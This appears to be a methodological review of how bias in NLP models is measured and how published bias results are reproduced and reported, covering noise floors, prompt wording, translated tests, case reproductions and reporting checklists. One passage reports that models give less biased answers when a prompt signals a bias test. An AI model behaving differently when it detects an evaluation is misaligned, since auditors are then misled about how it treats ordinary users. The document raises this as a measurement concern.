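For future audits, Morla and colleagues compare two designs that each have a 97% chance of detecting a shift half as large as the standard deviation between runs. One uses 50 profiles with two runs each, and the other uses 36 profiles with three runs each. They prefer the second, although it needs 108 calls per group instead of 100, because the third run gives a better estimate of the noise floor.

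### Separating the effect of wording from repetition

Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary for one wording, but they can also vary between reasonable wordings of the same question. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured the two effects separately in *BiAxisBias*. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, wording the question five ways and setting the temperature to zero. In 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs, the answer differed across the five wordings.

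Some of those answers would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. To find out how many, the researchers compared three different wordings with three identical calls for 320 of the combinations. At least one answer differed in 10.5% of combinations with the different wordings and in 6.3% with the identical calls, a difference of 4.25 percentage points (interval 1.0 to 7.5). Wording therefore had an effect, but answers changed more than half as often when the calls were identical.

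The number of calls matters here, as the number of groups does in AgentFairBench, because three answers have more chances to disagree than two. For yes/no questions, the share of cases with any disagreement among three runs is exactly 1.5 times the share for two runs, so 6.3% corresponds to a two-run noise floor of 4.2%.

Rewording changed the models' scores more than their order. Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five questions. Compared with the overall ranking, four of the questions each reversed at most one of the 28 pairs of models, and the fifth reversed four. A reader could therefore be fairly confident about which models agreed with the most stereotypes in this type of question, but not about the exact percentage for any model.

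*BanglaBBQ* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test of social stereotypes in Bangladesh. GPT-4.1-mini's English bias score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings, but every model leaned towards the stereotypes under every wording. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with the first wording and the most biased with the second. Most of the runs with the second wording also used different server software, so it isn't clear which difference changed the ranking. Changing only one at a time could have separated their effects.

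One solution is to spread the questions over many wordings. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) builds 54 versions of each prompt by combining three openings, three sets of instructions, three endings and two orders. Gan and colleagues tested how much this variety helps when the number of calls is fixed. They had collected answers to 360 prompt templates, which varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the perspective and the tone. They simulated audits of 200 answers per model and compared each result with the average over all 360 templates.

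| How the audit used its 200 answers | Average error in the score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.6 points | 20.6% |
| Random mix of templates and statements | 1.9 points | 4.8% |
| Equal coverage of 18 types of prompt | 1.8 points | 5.5% |

An auditor can thus measure much more accurately without paying for more calls, and a random mix of templates works about as well as a balanced one. The errors are distances from the average over this set of templates. That average may be precise but irrelevant to people who use the model in ways the set doesn't cover.

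Using several prompt wordings also doesn't correct an error that all of them share. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or made clear that it was a test. If every wording looks like a bias test, the average result may describe how the model behaves when tested rather than how it treats ordinary users. The study covered only a few models and tasks, all in English, and its prompts mentioned gender quite directly.

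### A noise floor for translated bias tests

Rewording can also be used to estimate the noise floor when an audit compares languages. Researchers often translate an English bias test and treat a lower score as a sign that the model is less biased in the other language. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, asked how much the score would change if the language stayed the same. The study tested ten open models on 362 English items, each with a stereotyped continuation and one that contradicted the stereotype. A score of 0.5 meant the two continuations were equally likely under the model, and a higher score meant the stereotyped one was more likely. The method uses the models' probabilities directly, without sampling, so repeating the same measurement would have shown no noise.

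Kumar therefore reworded the English items by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. As a further check, Kumar had a language model rewrite 100 of them. The average score typically moved by 0.008 after the machine rewording, and this became the noise floor.

Most of that floor comes from the limited number of items. Individual scores changed by a standard deviation of about 0.20, so by the earlier rule for absolute gaps, an average over 360 items would typically be off by

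0.8 × 0.20 / √360 ≈ 0.008

even if rewording had no consistent effect. A larger test would have a lower floor. The floor also depends on how thoroughly the items change. German often returned the original sentence, which gave the lowest floor of the three languages, and Japanese gave the highest.

After the items were translated into seven languages, scores fell in all 70 combinations of model and language. The average drop ranged from 0.007 in Spanish to 0.030 in Hindi. To test whether chance could explain the drops, Kumar compared each translated item with its English original and randomly reversed the signs of the changes 20,000 times, as in the paired permutation test for training runs. After correction for multiple tests, 28 of the 70 drops were significant, while none of the 30 comparisons with reworded English were.

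Those 70 results are not independent, because all ten models were tested on the same translations. Kumar also averaged each item's change across the models and compared it with the change from rewording the English. Hindi, Swahili and Korean had clearly larger drops than reworded English. Arabic, Chinese and French were borderline, and Spanish showed no reliable difference.

Kumar also checked how small a change the test could detect by artificially raising the scores of reworded English items. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of attempts, one of 0.04 in 70%, and one of 0.02 in only 19%. Since many of the measured drops were around 0.02, the lack of a significant result for one model is only weak evidence that its score did not drop. Detecting a drop of that size reliably would take about 850 items.

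Even the clear drops do not show that the models are fairer in Hindi or Korean. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Preferences in other languages were about as strong but followed a different pattern, so more of them cancelled out in the average. Poor translation explained only part of this difference, since the correlation was still only 0.27 for the 69% of translations that a language model judged fully faithful.

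Coding errors could have hidden the drops altogether and led an auditor to report, after an apparently careful statistical test, that language made no difference. In one release of StereoSet, the source of 200 of the items, the label 0 marks the sentence that contradicts the stereotype, which is easy to read the wrong way round. When Kumar deliberately reintroduced this error and a similar one in the labels for BBQ, the English score fell to 0.49 and none of the drops remained significant.

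### When the evaluation method changes

Rankings that stay the same when prompts are reworded may still change when the auditor uses another kind of test. Gan and colleagues converted their 200 statements into four formats, including versions modelled on BBQ and StereoSet. Nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order in at least one format. Some of those models had nearly equal scores, but for five of the nine pairs the intervals showed clear differences in opposite directions.

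In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models in three ways: by their share of correct answers on BBQ, by another language model's ratings of their replies to provocative questions, and by how much the emotional tone of their text changed with the group in the prompt. For nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second in the ratings and third for tone. For gender bias, Flan-T5-XL came first in the ratings and last for tone.

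The methods disagree partly because they reward different answers. One BBQ question described a British friend who had been rude to the guests at a party and asked who was a rude guest. Llama replied that this was not answerable, and BBQ counted the cautious reply as an error. In the ratings, where 10 means unbiased, Flan-T5-XL's reply that men are obsessed with sports because "They are competitive" received 7. A Llama model's longer answer about social and cultural causes received 5 and therefore counted as biased. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models ranked.

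The experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement is noise, because the researchers did not repeat the measurements or calculate how similar the rankings were. With only five models, a few close scores could change the order considerably. The printed formula for the ratings also makes the work harder to repeat. It gives the share of biased answers, so a higher score should be worse, but in the charts, higher scores are better. Anyone who followed the formula without reversing the result would rank the models in reverse order.

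Berrayana and colleagues recommend comparing models by rank rather than by absolute score. This is reasonable when only the wording varies, since the order of models in BiAxisBias was mostly stable across equivalent questions. Their own rankings are a reason not to extend the advice to different methods. A developer choosing between two models would do better to pick the test closest to the intended use, run it several times on both, and check whether the difference between the models is larger than the variation between runs.

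## Reproducing a published bias result

A team that checks someone else's bias score has to make all the same choices as the original researchers, often without knowing what those choices were. Researchers have documented several such attempts in detail, mostly for word embeddings and small models published between 2019 and 2021. They suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Write down the claim to test, including the number, the dataset and the comparison.
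2. Obtain the exact version of the data, and the code if it exists.
3. List every detail that neither the paper nor the code settles.
4. Ask the authors about those details.
5. Run the experiment with each plausible choice for whatever is still unknown.
6. Judge the value, the finding and the conclusion separately.

### Fixing the claim and the tolerance

A paper may give two versions of the same number, and anyone trying to reproduce it first has to find out which is right. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* reports how strongly each model's bias scores react to a change in the prompt. For Vicuna-13b, the figure is 0.396 in the text and 0.596 in the table. The text also says the scores changed by nearly 60%, which fits 0.596, but the three individual changes listed in the table average 0.397, which fits 0.396.

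The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a match. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes one number from each paper and sorts the outcomes into three categories: at least one attempt matched the number within a set tolerance, attempts gave results but none matched, or no attempt gave a usable result. The last two should be kept separate because an experiment that never ran is not evidence against the original number. The "at least one" rule is more likely to produce a false match when the score is noisy. If each attempt has a 20% chance of landing within the tolerance by luck, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one match.

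It is safer to compare the published score with the average of the new runs. Suppose the published score came from one training run, and the new team makes n runs with different random seeds on the same test set. Let s be the standard deviation of the new scores. If nothing relevant differs and the scores are bell-shaped, the published score should be within

k × s × √(1 + 1/n)

of the new average in 95% of cases, where k is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for twenty. With s = 0.02, the tolerance is 0.061 after five runs and 0.043 after twenty. It can't shrink much further, because the 1 under the square root represents the noise in the published run, and new runs can't remove that. The formula also assumes that the original team reported an ordinary run, not the best of several.

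### Rebuilding an experiment without its code

*Bad Seeds*, a 2021 paper by Maria Antoniak and David Mimno, gathered 178 lists of seed words for word-association tests from eighteen widely cited papers and argued that the lists themselves can distort bias scores. For *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues had these lists but none of the code, so they rewrote the whole experiment. They trained 20 word-embedding models on each of four collections (newspaper articles, Wikipedia articles and two sets of book reviews), using a different random redraw of the documents for each model.

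The paper left out some model settings and did not always make clear which of two bias scores a result used. It also didn't explain how to combine the 20 models. Combining them isn't straightforward, because a redraw can omit the only documents that contain a rare word, so some models have no embedding for some seed words. After considering several approaches, the team averaged the results for each pair of lists over only the models that contained every word in both.

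Antoniak answered the team's emails quickly, which settled many of these questions. But embedding programs usually ignore words that occur fewer than a minimum number of times, and neither the paper nor the emails gave a consistent figure for this minimum. The team therefore trained models with minimums of 0, 10 and 100.

Preprocessing caused the most visible mismatch. The number of documents was the same or nearly the same in every collection. The team tried many ways of preparing the text, but the number of different words never matched.

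| Collection | Vocabulary, original | Vocabulary, reproduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 162,998 | 109,713 | −33% |
| Wikipedia | 546,828 | 228,318 | −58% |
| Reviews of romance novels | 214,572 | 249,114 | +16% |
| Reviews of history and biography | 163,171 | 193,012 | +18% |

A single difference in cleaning, such as keeping capital letters, would normally move all four numbers in the same direction. Here two went down and two went up, so the two teams probably differed in several steps. The original paper may also contain an error, since the reproduced figure for Wikipedia is much closer to the dataset's official statistics.

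Most of the findings held despite the mismatch in vocabulary, perhaps because most of the extra words were rare and seed words tend to be common. Lists of female words taken from different papers gave very different scores for the word "unpleasantness". The pairing of words also mattered. Matching each female word with its male counterpart produced a measure that separated male from female words. With the pairs shuffled, the measure still picked out words related to gender but put "mother" and "boyfriend" at the same end of the scale.

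Antoniak and Mimno found that pairs of lists with similar meanings gave a less clear-cut direction of bias, but they showed this only for Wikipedia. Van der Togt and colleagues reproduced the result on Wikipedia and found the same trend in the newspaper articles. In the book reviews, however, the trend was almost absent or slightly reversed, so it is less general than the original paper might suggest.

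### When an author supplies the settings

In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce gender bias in a model that writes dialogue for characters in LIGHT, a fantasy game. They chose LIGHT because its dialogue was the most biased of six datasets they examined. Their first method swaps gendered words in the training text, much as the MultiBERTs experiment did. The second adds new dialogue that people wrote with gender equality in mind. The third, bias-controlled training, gives each training example a marker showing whether the reply contains female words, male words, both or neither. The user can then choose a marker to request that type of reply.

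Eaton and Naghavi (2022), in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, found the methods well described, but three details were missing: the starting pretrained model, the fine-tuning settings, and the stopping rule. Emily Dinan sent them the first two, including a command for downloading the model. They chose their own stopping rule. They reduced the mini-batch size to 20 because their single graphics processor had too little memory for the original size.

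The bias score was the share of male words among all gendered words in the model's replies. Eaton and Naghavi computed it separately for four situations, depending on which gendered words the human reply in the test data contained.

| Human reply contains | No mitigation | Bias-controlled training | All three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gendered words | 45% | 57% | 44% |
| Only female words | 42% | 5% | 2% |
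| Only male words | 52% | 94% | 97% |
| Both | 46% | 36% | 43% |

The second and third rows strongly support the claim that the markers control the gender of the words. In the first row, the percentages matter little because the combined methods cut gendered words from 5.5% of all words to 0.3%. The last row is harder to judge. The right target is the share of male words in the human replies, which need not be 50% because a reply with at least one word of each gender can contain more of one than the other. Eaton and Naghavi used 50% as the target, and by that standard both treated models did worse than the untreated one.

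The score without mitigation differed most from the original, and it was lower. In three of the four situations, the untreated model used more female words than male ones. The reproduction therefore supports the claim that these methods can control gendered language, but its untreated model shows little of the male bias they were supposed to correct.

Eaton and Naghavi suggest two causes. Their stopping rule may have differed from the original team's, since their models' replies overlapped more with the human replies than the original models' did. The original team may also have counted gendered words with a list of 421 words instead of the full list of 1,049, although the original paper names the full list. The second explanation would be easy to test on the untreated model, because it only requires recounting the words in the saved replies with the shorter list.

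The results also do not show how much of the difference is due to the random seed, because the tables give only one value for each model. Training the untreated model took 1.3 hours on one processor. Four more runs with different seeds would have taken about five hours and given a first estimate of the spread.

### When the missing details stay missing

*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to remove gender bias from word embeddings. An older method, Hard Debias, finds the direction in which "he" differs from "she" and removes it from other words. Wang and colleagues argued that word frequency distorts this direction, so their method first removes a component related to frequency and then applies Hard Debias.

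One of their tests takes the words that leaned most strongly male or female in the original embeddings and uses k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the treated versions into two groups. If the groups match the original genders for 100% of the words, the bias is still fully visible, while a 50% match is no better than chance. K-means starts from random positions, so its result can depend on the random seed.

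Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021), in *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, had the original code but reported that two details were missing: the seed for k-means, and whether to normalise the embeddings (scale them all to the same length). According to a footnote in the original paper, normalising was unnecessary, which partly resolves the second question. Aekula and colleagues tried several seeds, with and without normalising, and reported the best result. They did not contact the original authors.

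| Words of each gender | Hard Debias, published | Hard Debias, reproduced | Double-Hard, published | Double-Hard, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.0% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 66.5% |
| 500 | 62.1% | 80.2% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| 1,000 | 68.1% | 80.2% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

The values did not reproduce, with differences of 11 to 19 percentage points. The new method still beat the old one by nearly the same margin, 6 to 10 points in the reproduction compared with 7 to 9 in the original. At the reproduced value of 66.5%, a clear trace of gender remains, so readers can no longer conclude from the published 51.5% that the method removed almost all traces.

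The missing seed probably doesn't explain the gap. Aekula and colleagues had already picked the most favourable of the seeds they tried, and their result for 100 words was still 15 points above the published one. They don't say how many seeds they tried, so the original result may still have come from an unusually lucky one. They also noticed an inconsistency in the original paper, where a chart shows a best result of about 70% for the method but no figure in the table is above 59.5%. Part of the discrepancy therefore predates the reproduction. Running the same clustering program on both teams' finished embeddings would show whether the teams had diverged in the clustering or in the treatment.

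On the Word Embedding Association Test, the reproduced scores were comparable to the published ones. The association of men with careers and women with family fell from 1.81 to 1.53 and remained statistically significant. But Hard Debias alone lowered it to 1.55, so the extra step added almost nothing on this test. Tests of whether the embeddings remained useful matched the published results to within 0.5%.

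The strongest published evidence for the extra step comes from a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. On one type of sentence, the performance gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions was 29.0 points with the original embeddings, 19.7 with Hard Debias and 7.7 with the new method. Aekula and colleagues could not get the code for this test to run, so the result remains unchecked. Their reproduction also has less standing than Eaton and Naghavi's, which the journal ReScience C published after peer review. ReScience rejected the reproduction by Aekula and colleagues, according to their code repository, *MLRC 2020 Double Hard Debias*.

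### Rerunning a method on other data

A team can also apply a published method to datasets outside the original study. In an appendix to their survey of toxic speech detection, Garg and colleagues reran the methods that Zhou and colleagues had tested on Founta, a large collection of tweets, then tried one of them, LearnedMixIn, on two smaller collections. LearnedMixIn first trains a simple model to use a suspected shortcut, such as the presence of certain words. It then trains the main classifier in combination with the simple model, so that the main classifier gains little from learning the same shortcut.

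The table shows the false positive rates before and after mitigation. "Black-aligned" tweets are those whose language resembles African American English.

| Dataset | Black-aligned, before | Black-aligned, after | White-aligned, before | White-aligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 11.5% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Davidson | 0.9% | 30.8% | 3.2% | 19.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

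On Founta, the group gap shrank from 7.5 percentage points to 4.8. On Davidson, a gap of 2.3 points in favour of Black-aligned tweets became a gap of 11.5 points against them. Zhou and colleagues had tested the method only on Founta, so the Davidson result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that the method may increase bias on other datasets.

The tables give single values, without a spread or the number of tweets behind each rate. If Founta's test set had 200 harmless Black-aligned tweets, the improvement would be a drop from 23 false positives to 15, and another seed might produce a similar change without any mitigation. With several thousand tweets, sampling error would be small, but the variation between training runs would still be unknown. Single runs also can't rank LearnedMixIn against two methods that filter the training data, because their rates of 7.3% and 7.7% are too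 close to its 7.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a control model on a randomly chosen third of the tweets. In the rerun, the row labelled "Random" has a false positive rate of 5.8% for Black-aligned tweets, lower than LearnedMixIn's, so discarding data at random appeared to work better than the mitigation method. The row for AFLite, a more elaborate filter, has the same four figures as the random control, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

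The change on Davidson is too large to be sampling error. A rate of 0.9% requires at least 106 tweets, because a single error among fewer would round to a higher figure. The rise to 30.8% therefore means at least about 30 more false positives. But a single run isn't enough to tell whether the method usually fails on this dataset or this run went wrong. False positives also rose sixfold for white-aligned tweets, so the classifier had become much more likely to flag tweets in general. Garg and colleagues kept the original settings, which may not suit a smaller dataset, and they suggest that the small amount of data contributed to the problem. Training with several seeds on a subset of Founta the size of Davidson would test that explanation.

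Their reruns of gender mitigation methods show another way that results can mislead. One classifier had the lowest bias score for false positives of all those tested on Davidson, 0.004, because it flagged almost nothing. It missed every toxic tweet, giving it a false negative rate of 1.0. Its F1 score was still 0.901, presumably because the score was averaged over both labels and most tweets were harmless.

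The same row lists a score of 1.846 for group differences in missed toxic tweets. Under the survey's formula, this score should be zero, because a classifier that misses every toxic tweet has the same miss rate for every group. The columns may describe different test sets, or the calculation may contain a mistake. With saved predictions, a researcher could find out which in minutes, whereas another training run might only repeat the mistake.

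### Missing models and altered prompts

A bias result can be hard to reproduce because the language model itself is unavailable. Before testing the effect of prompt wording, *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* tried to replicate two earlier studies of gender bias. In the first, Onorati and colleagues (2023) asked models questions such as whether women or men prefer a certain subject. Their code was public, but for several models it pointed to files on their own computers, so the replication covered only Flan-T5, a family of models that anyone can download. For the second study, by Dong and colleagues (2024), the replication used one of several datasets and only some of the larger models. Overall patterns were consistent with the originals, but some results for individual models differed noticeably.

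The team then put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each of Onorati and colleagues' prompts. The bias score of the largest Flan-T5 model fell from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of questions and from 0.78 to 0.17 on another. All eight scores (four model sizes on two sets of questions) moved closer to zero, and both scores for one model changed sign.

The paper suggests that the added words may activate what the model learned about fairness. Another possible explanation is that the answers became less varied. Entropy, which measures this variety, also fell in all eight cases, in one of them from 0.96 to 0.35. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every question shows little difference between subjects, so its bias score can approach zero without any change in its associations with women and men. Publishing the share of each answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

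For Dong and colleagues' study, the team told the models to complete a description "while inferring the described person's gender". Scores also changed considerably, but this instruction arguably changes the task. A reproduction should therefore begin with the exact original prompt, as this team's did. If the score matches with the original prompt and changes with new wording, the published value is correct but applies more narrowly than readers may have assumed.

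### Telling a missing detail from a false claim

A mismatch with the published result is weak evidence on its own that the claim is false. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, notes that technical and methodological factors often make exact reproduction impossible. The most informative test is to vary the unknown details of the original experiment and see whether the finding depends on them.

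Suppose a paper reports that a mitigation method lowers the equalized odds difference by 0.05 but doesn't give its rule for handling doubtful labels. For each of three plausible rules, a second team trains 16 models with the method and 16 without it. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, each measured reduction has a margin of error of about 0.035.

| Reduction under the three rules | Interpretation |
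|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06 | The finding holds, and the missing rule hardly matters |
| 0.05, 0.00 and 0.00 | The finding may depend on the rule, so the rule is part of the claim |
| 0.00, 0.00 and 0.00 | The evidence is against a reduction of 0.05 under any of these rules |
| 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, with much lower scores overall | The value differs, and the runs are too few to confirm or reject the finding |

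The second row needs a further check, because the more rules the team tries, the more likely one is to match the original result by chance. Before reporting that a rule explains the result, the team should rerun it with new seeds. It should also publish the outcome for every rule, not just the closest match.

Even the third row doesn't prove that the original researchers made a mistake. They may have used a fourth rule that nobody thought of, like the undocumented preprocessing that explained the mismatches for MoverScore. The case against the claim is much stronger if they supply the missing rule and the reduction still doesn't appear than if nobody asked them.

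If the original authors still have their predictions, the second team can recompute the score without training anything. If the recomputed score matches the published one, the calculation is sound, and the difference between the two teams' results must come from the data, the training or chance. Otherwise, the error is in the scoring or the reporting.

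## What to report, and whether reporting rules work

Many of the details that stalled those reproductions, such as a stopping rule or a minimum word count, would have taken one line each to write down. A complete record for a small text classifier fits on about two pages, but it is less clear whether checklists get researchers to write one.

### A sample record

The record below describes an invented study in which a team trained a toxicity classifier 20 times with a mitigation method and 20 times without it, then compared false positive rates for harmless comments about groups A and B. The group sizes match the earlier examples.

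| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Version 1.2, downloaded 3 March 2026; 104,200 comments expected and obtained; checksum published |
| Text changes, in order | Links become "URL", then user names become "MENTION"; the model itself lowercases the text |
| Labels | Most common answer of ten raters; "Very Toxic" merged with "Toxic"; ties and "Hard to Say" dropped |
| Groups | At least five of ten raters saw a mention; comments about both groups count for neither |
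| Split | 80,000 training, 10,000 validation, 10,000 test, after cleaning; same share of each group and label in every part; IDs published |
| Test comments | A: 200 harmless, 50 toxic. B: 2,000 harmless, 500 toxic |
| Model and length limit | BERT base, uncased; 128 tokens, cut at the end; 6% of comments about A and 5% of those about B were longer |
| Training | Mini-batches of 32, learning rate 0.00002, three epochs, final weights kept |
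| Settings tried | Four learning rates per method, one run each; best balanced accuracy on validation data |
| Evaluation | Batches of 64, last batch kept, padding masked, dropout off; threshold 0.5, fixed in advance |
| Pooling | Rates computed once from the counts of the whole test set; no label changed at batch size 1 |
| Software and precision | PyTorch 2.7.1, transformers 4.52.4, one NVIDIA A100 processor, 32-bit arithmetic |
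| Seeds | Split: 7. Starting weights: 1–20. Data order: 101–120. Dropout: 201–220. Same for both methods |
| Selection of runs | 40 started, 40 finished, none excluded |
| Main score, chosen before training | FPR(A) − FPR(B), with its sign |
| Result | Without the method: mean 3.0 points, standard deviation 2.0. With it: mean 1.0, standard deviation 1.8 |
| Paired difference | −2.0 points. 95% interval: −2.9 to −1.1 across runs; −4.1 to 0.1 across runs and test comments |

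A second table lists the filters in the order the team applied them. The full version would also divide each count by label.

| Filter | All comments removed | About A | About B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied or doubtful label | 1,300 | 90 | 400 |
| Duplicate text | 2,600 | 300 | 650 |
| Fewer than three words | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Comments left | 100,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

These counts show that the duplicate filter removed 11% of the remaining comments about A but only 2.5% of those about B. Someone may have posted the same message hundreds of times, or the filter may wrongly merge short, similar comments. A team that gets a different gap could start by checking this step.

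The last row of the record gives two intervals, one for these test comments only and one that also allows for the choice of comments. The method clearly lowered the average gap on these comments. But a drop of 2 points amounts to about four of the 200 harmless comments about A, and the interval just includes zero when the Multi-Bootstrap also redraws the comments.

For an audit of a finished language model, the exact prompts, the model version, the temperature and the noise floor for each decision would replace the training rows.

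### Releasing the predictions

The most useful file to publish with this record has one row per test comment, containing an ID, the true label, the number of raters who saw each group, and the model's score in each of the 40 runs. The 400,000 scores take up a few megabytes.

With this file, other people can compute the equalized odds difference, replace differences with ratios, try another threshold or calculate their own bootstrap intervals. They can check whether the team mistakenly averaged over batches. Because the file gives the number of raters rather than a yes or no, they can also apply a looser or stricter rule for group membership. They cannot test a new cleaning rule, which would change the text the model reads, or run a word-association test, which needs the embeddings.

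Privacy rules and licences sometimes forbid such a file. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main NLP conferences, warns in its guidance that some sources do not allow researchers to infer protected categories such as gender, sexual orientation or health status. It also says that material derived from research data should be used only in research. *From Guidelines to Practice* notes that platform terms are one reason many tweet collections contain only post IDs. Detailed social media data can also reveal who someone is when combined with other sources.

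The danger depends on what the group label describes. Labelling a comment's topic does little harm, but if the label is a guess about the author's ethnicity or sexuality, a file with public post IDs becomes a list of people presumed to have that attribute.

Replacing the IDs with random numbers helps. A plain hash (a code computed from the ID) helps less, because anyone can hash the known IDs and look for matches. Even with random numbers, someone who has the original comments and the model could score the comments again and use the scores to link each comment to its random number, so the team might round the scores or give access only under an agreement.

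If none of this is allowed, the team can publish the four counts (TP, FP, TN and FN) for each group and run. These 320 numbers are enough to recompute every error rate at the chosen threshold, but not to try other thresholds or resample the comments for a paired comparison.

### What two checklists ask for

Dodge's *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) has 18 items about results, repeated experiments and datasets. The current ACL Rolling Review checklist, which also covers ethics, has 18 detailed questions grouped under five general ones. The table compares both with the sample record.

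| Part of the record | Dodge | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Asks for a download link | Guidance asks for the version |
| Cleaning rules | Asks for all preprocessing steps and any excluded data | Guidance asks how data were preprocessed; a separate question covers packages and their settings |
| Items removed per group | No | No |
| Label merging and group rules | Only as part of preprocessing | Only as part of preprocessing; guidance asks for the definition of bias |
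| Splits | Yes | Yes |
| Training batch size | Only as a hyperparameter (a training setting) | Only as a hyperparameter |
| Evaluation batch size | No | No |
| Pooling | Asks for a clear definition of the measure | Asks which evaluation package and settings authors used |
| Software versions | Yes, with the code | Yes |
| Numerical precision | No | No |
| Number of runs | Yes | Asks whether a result is a single run, a mean or a maximum |
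| Seed values | No | No; mentions seeds as a way to get error bars |
| Settings tried | Asks for ranges, method and criterion | Asks for results of the whole search, including failed attempts |
| Spread | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction for each item | No | No |

Both checklists cover preprocessing, but neither includes a question about how many items each filter removed from each group, or about evaluation batches. An author can satisfy both checklists' questions about seeds by reporting the number of runs and how much the results varied, without listing any seeds.

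These gaps matter less when authors release working code, because the scripts usually contain the batch sizes and sometimes the seeds. Dodge recommends linking to code in the final version of a paper and welcomes a link at submission.

### How authors answer

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to versions of the older checklist from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Dodge had curated the checklist being evaluated. Submitting authors answered "yes" 62.7% of the time. They said they explained their preprocessing and exclusions in 91.4% of submissions with new datasets, but claimed to link to their code in only 45.9% of all submissions.

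The true share at submission was probably lower. At NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. Magnusson and colleagues apply the same ratio to their own data and get 32.8%. They call this an estimate for accepted papers, although it follows from the rate for all submissions. Applying the ratio to the 47.5% of accepted papers that claimed a link would give 33.9%. Some authors add code later, and 74.4% of the final papers at NeurIPS 2019 linked to it.

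Some evidence suggests that the checklist helped. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after it was introduced than in 50 papers from a 2018 conference, which Dodge and others had checked manually in 2019. Reviewers rated submissions with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a five-point scale, than those without it. Of the reviewers who gave feedback, 77% found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

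These findings don't show that the checklist made results more reproducible. The earlier figures come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors describing their own work, so part of the increase may reflect their optimism. There was no comparison group without a checklist, and reporting habits may have been improving anyway. The reviewers judged how reproducible a paper looked and did not rerun its experiments. Authors who release code may also write more careful papers.

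Submissions with more "yes" answers tended to have higher acceptance rates, but those with "yes" for every item fell below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors carelessly ticked every box. Answers to each item changed by only 2.2 percentage points on average between conferences, so any early improvement had apparently stalled.

A longer comparison exists for how papers describe the people who label their data. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract these details from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The model's output matched a carefully checked human standard on 79.9% of values, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other. For each labelling task, the researchers calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported.

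This share was already rising before 2022, when the predecessor of today's ACL Rolling Review checklist appeared. It rose slightly more that year and then grew more slowly. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. The trend lines are also uncertain because they are based on only four years of papers on either side of the change. Large gaps remain. Papers described the annotators' training for 18.7% of tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Both details matter when annotators' labels are used to determine which comments count as toxic.

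ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, partly in the hope that authors would take more care. Jinnath and Zhao examined all 73,922 published answers from EMNLP 2025 in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). Authors answered "yes" to questions about data and experiments far more often than to those about human participants.

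In main-conference papers, 44.9% of explanations for "no" answers were blank or had ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao treat all of these as inadequate, which is too harsh. "We ran each model once" is a complete and honest answer to the question about error bars. Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. In 281 of 1,809 main-conference papers (15.5%), the authors answered "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used any data or code, and "yes" to a question that depended on it. The abstract gives 6%, which does not match these counts. The study has no unpublished answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether publishing the answers made authors more careful.

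### What helps people rerun the work

Studies of people trying to run published code give more direct evidence. In *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), Storks, Yu and colleagues looked for papers that students could reproduce on one graphics processor in reasonable time. They considered 24 and accurately reproduced three. Some of the rest had incomplete documentation or gave results that did not match the published ones. The team dropped others because they needed too much training time or a different computer system, so the count is not a failure rate for the field.

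They then asked 93 students to reproduce one of the three papers each. The students' results were within 3% of the published values on average, but setting up the code took them from less than an hour to nearly 30 hours, compared with about two hours for the researchers. No single measure of experience or understanding explained more than 18.5% of the variation in setup time. In their feedback, students cited documentation, code quality and access to the data.

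*From Guidelines to Practice* tested two kinds of help in 47 sessions. Each participant tried to run one of ten computational social science methods, including a bias analysis of word embeddings.

| What participants received | Sessions | Completed | Errors per session | Could compare output with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 18 | 72.2% | 3.6 | 22.2% |
| Improved documentation | 19 | 84.2% | 2.9 | 63.2% |
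| Improved documentation and a ready-made software environment | 10 | 90.0% | 0.8 | 20.0% |

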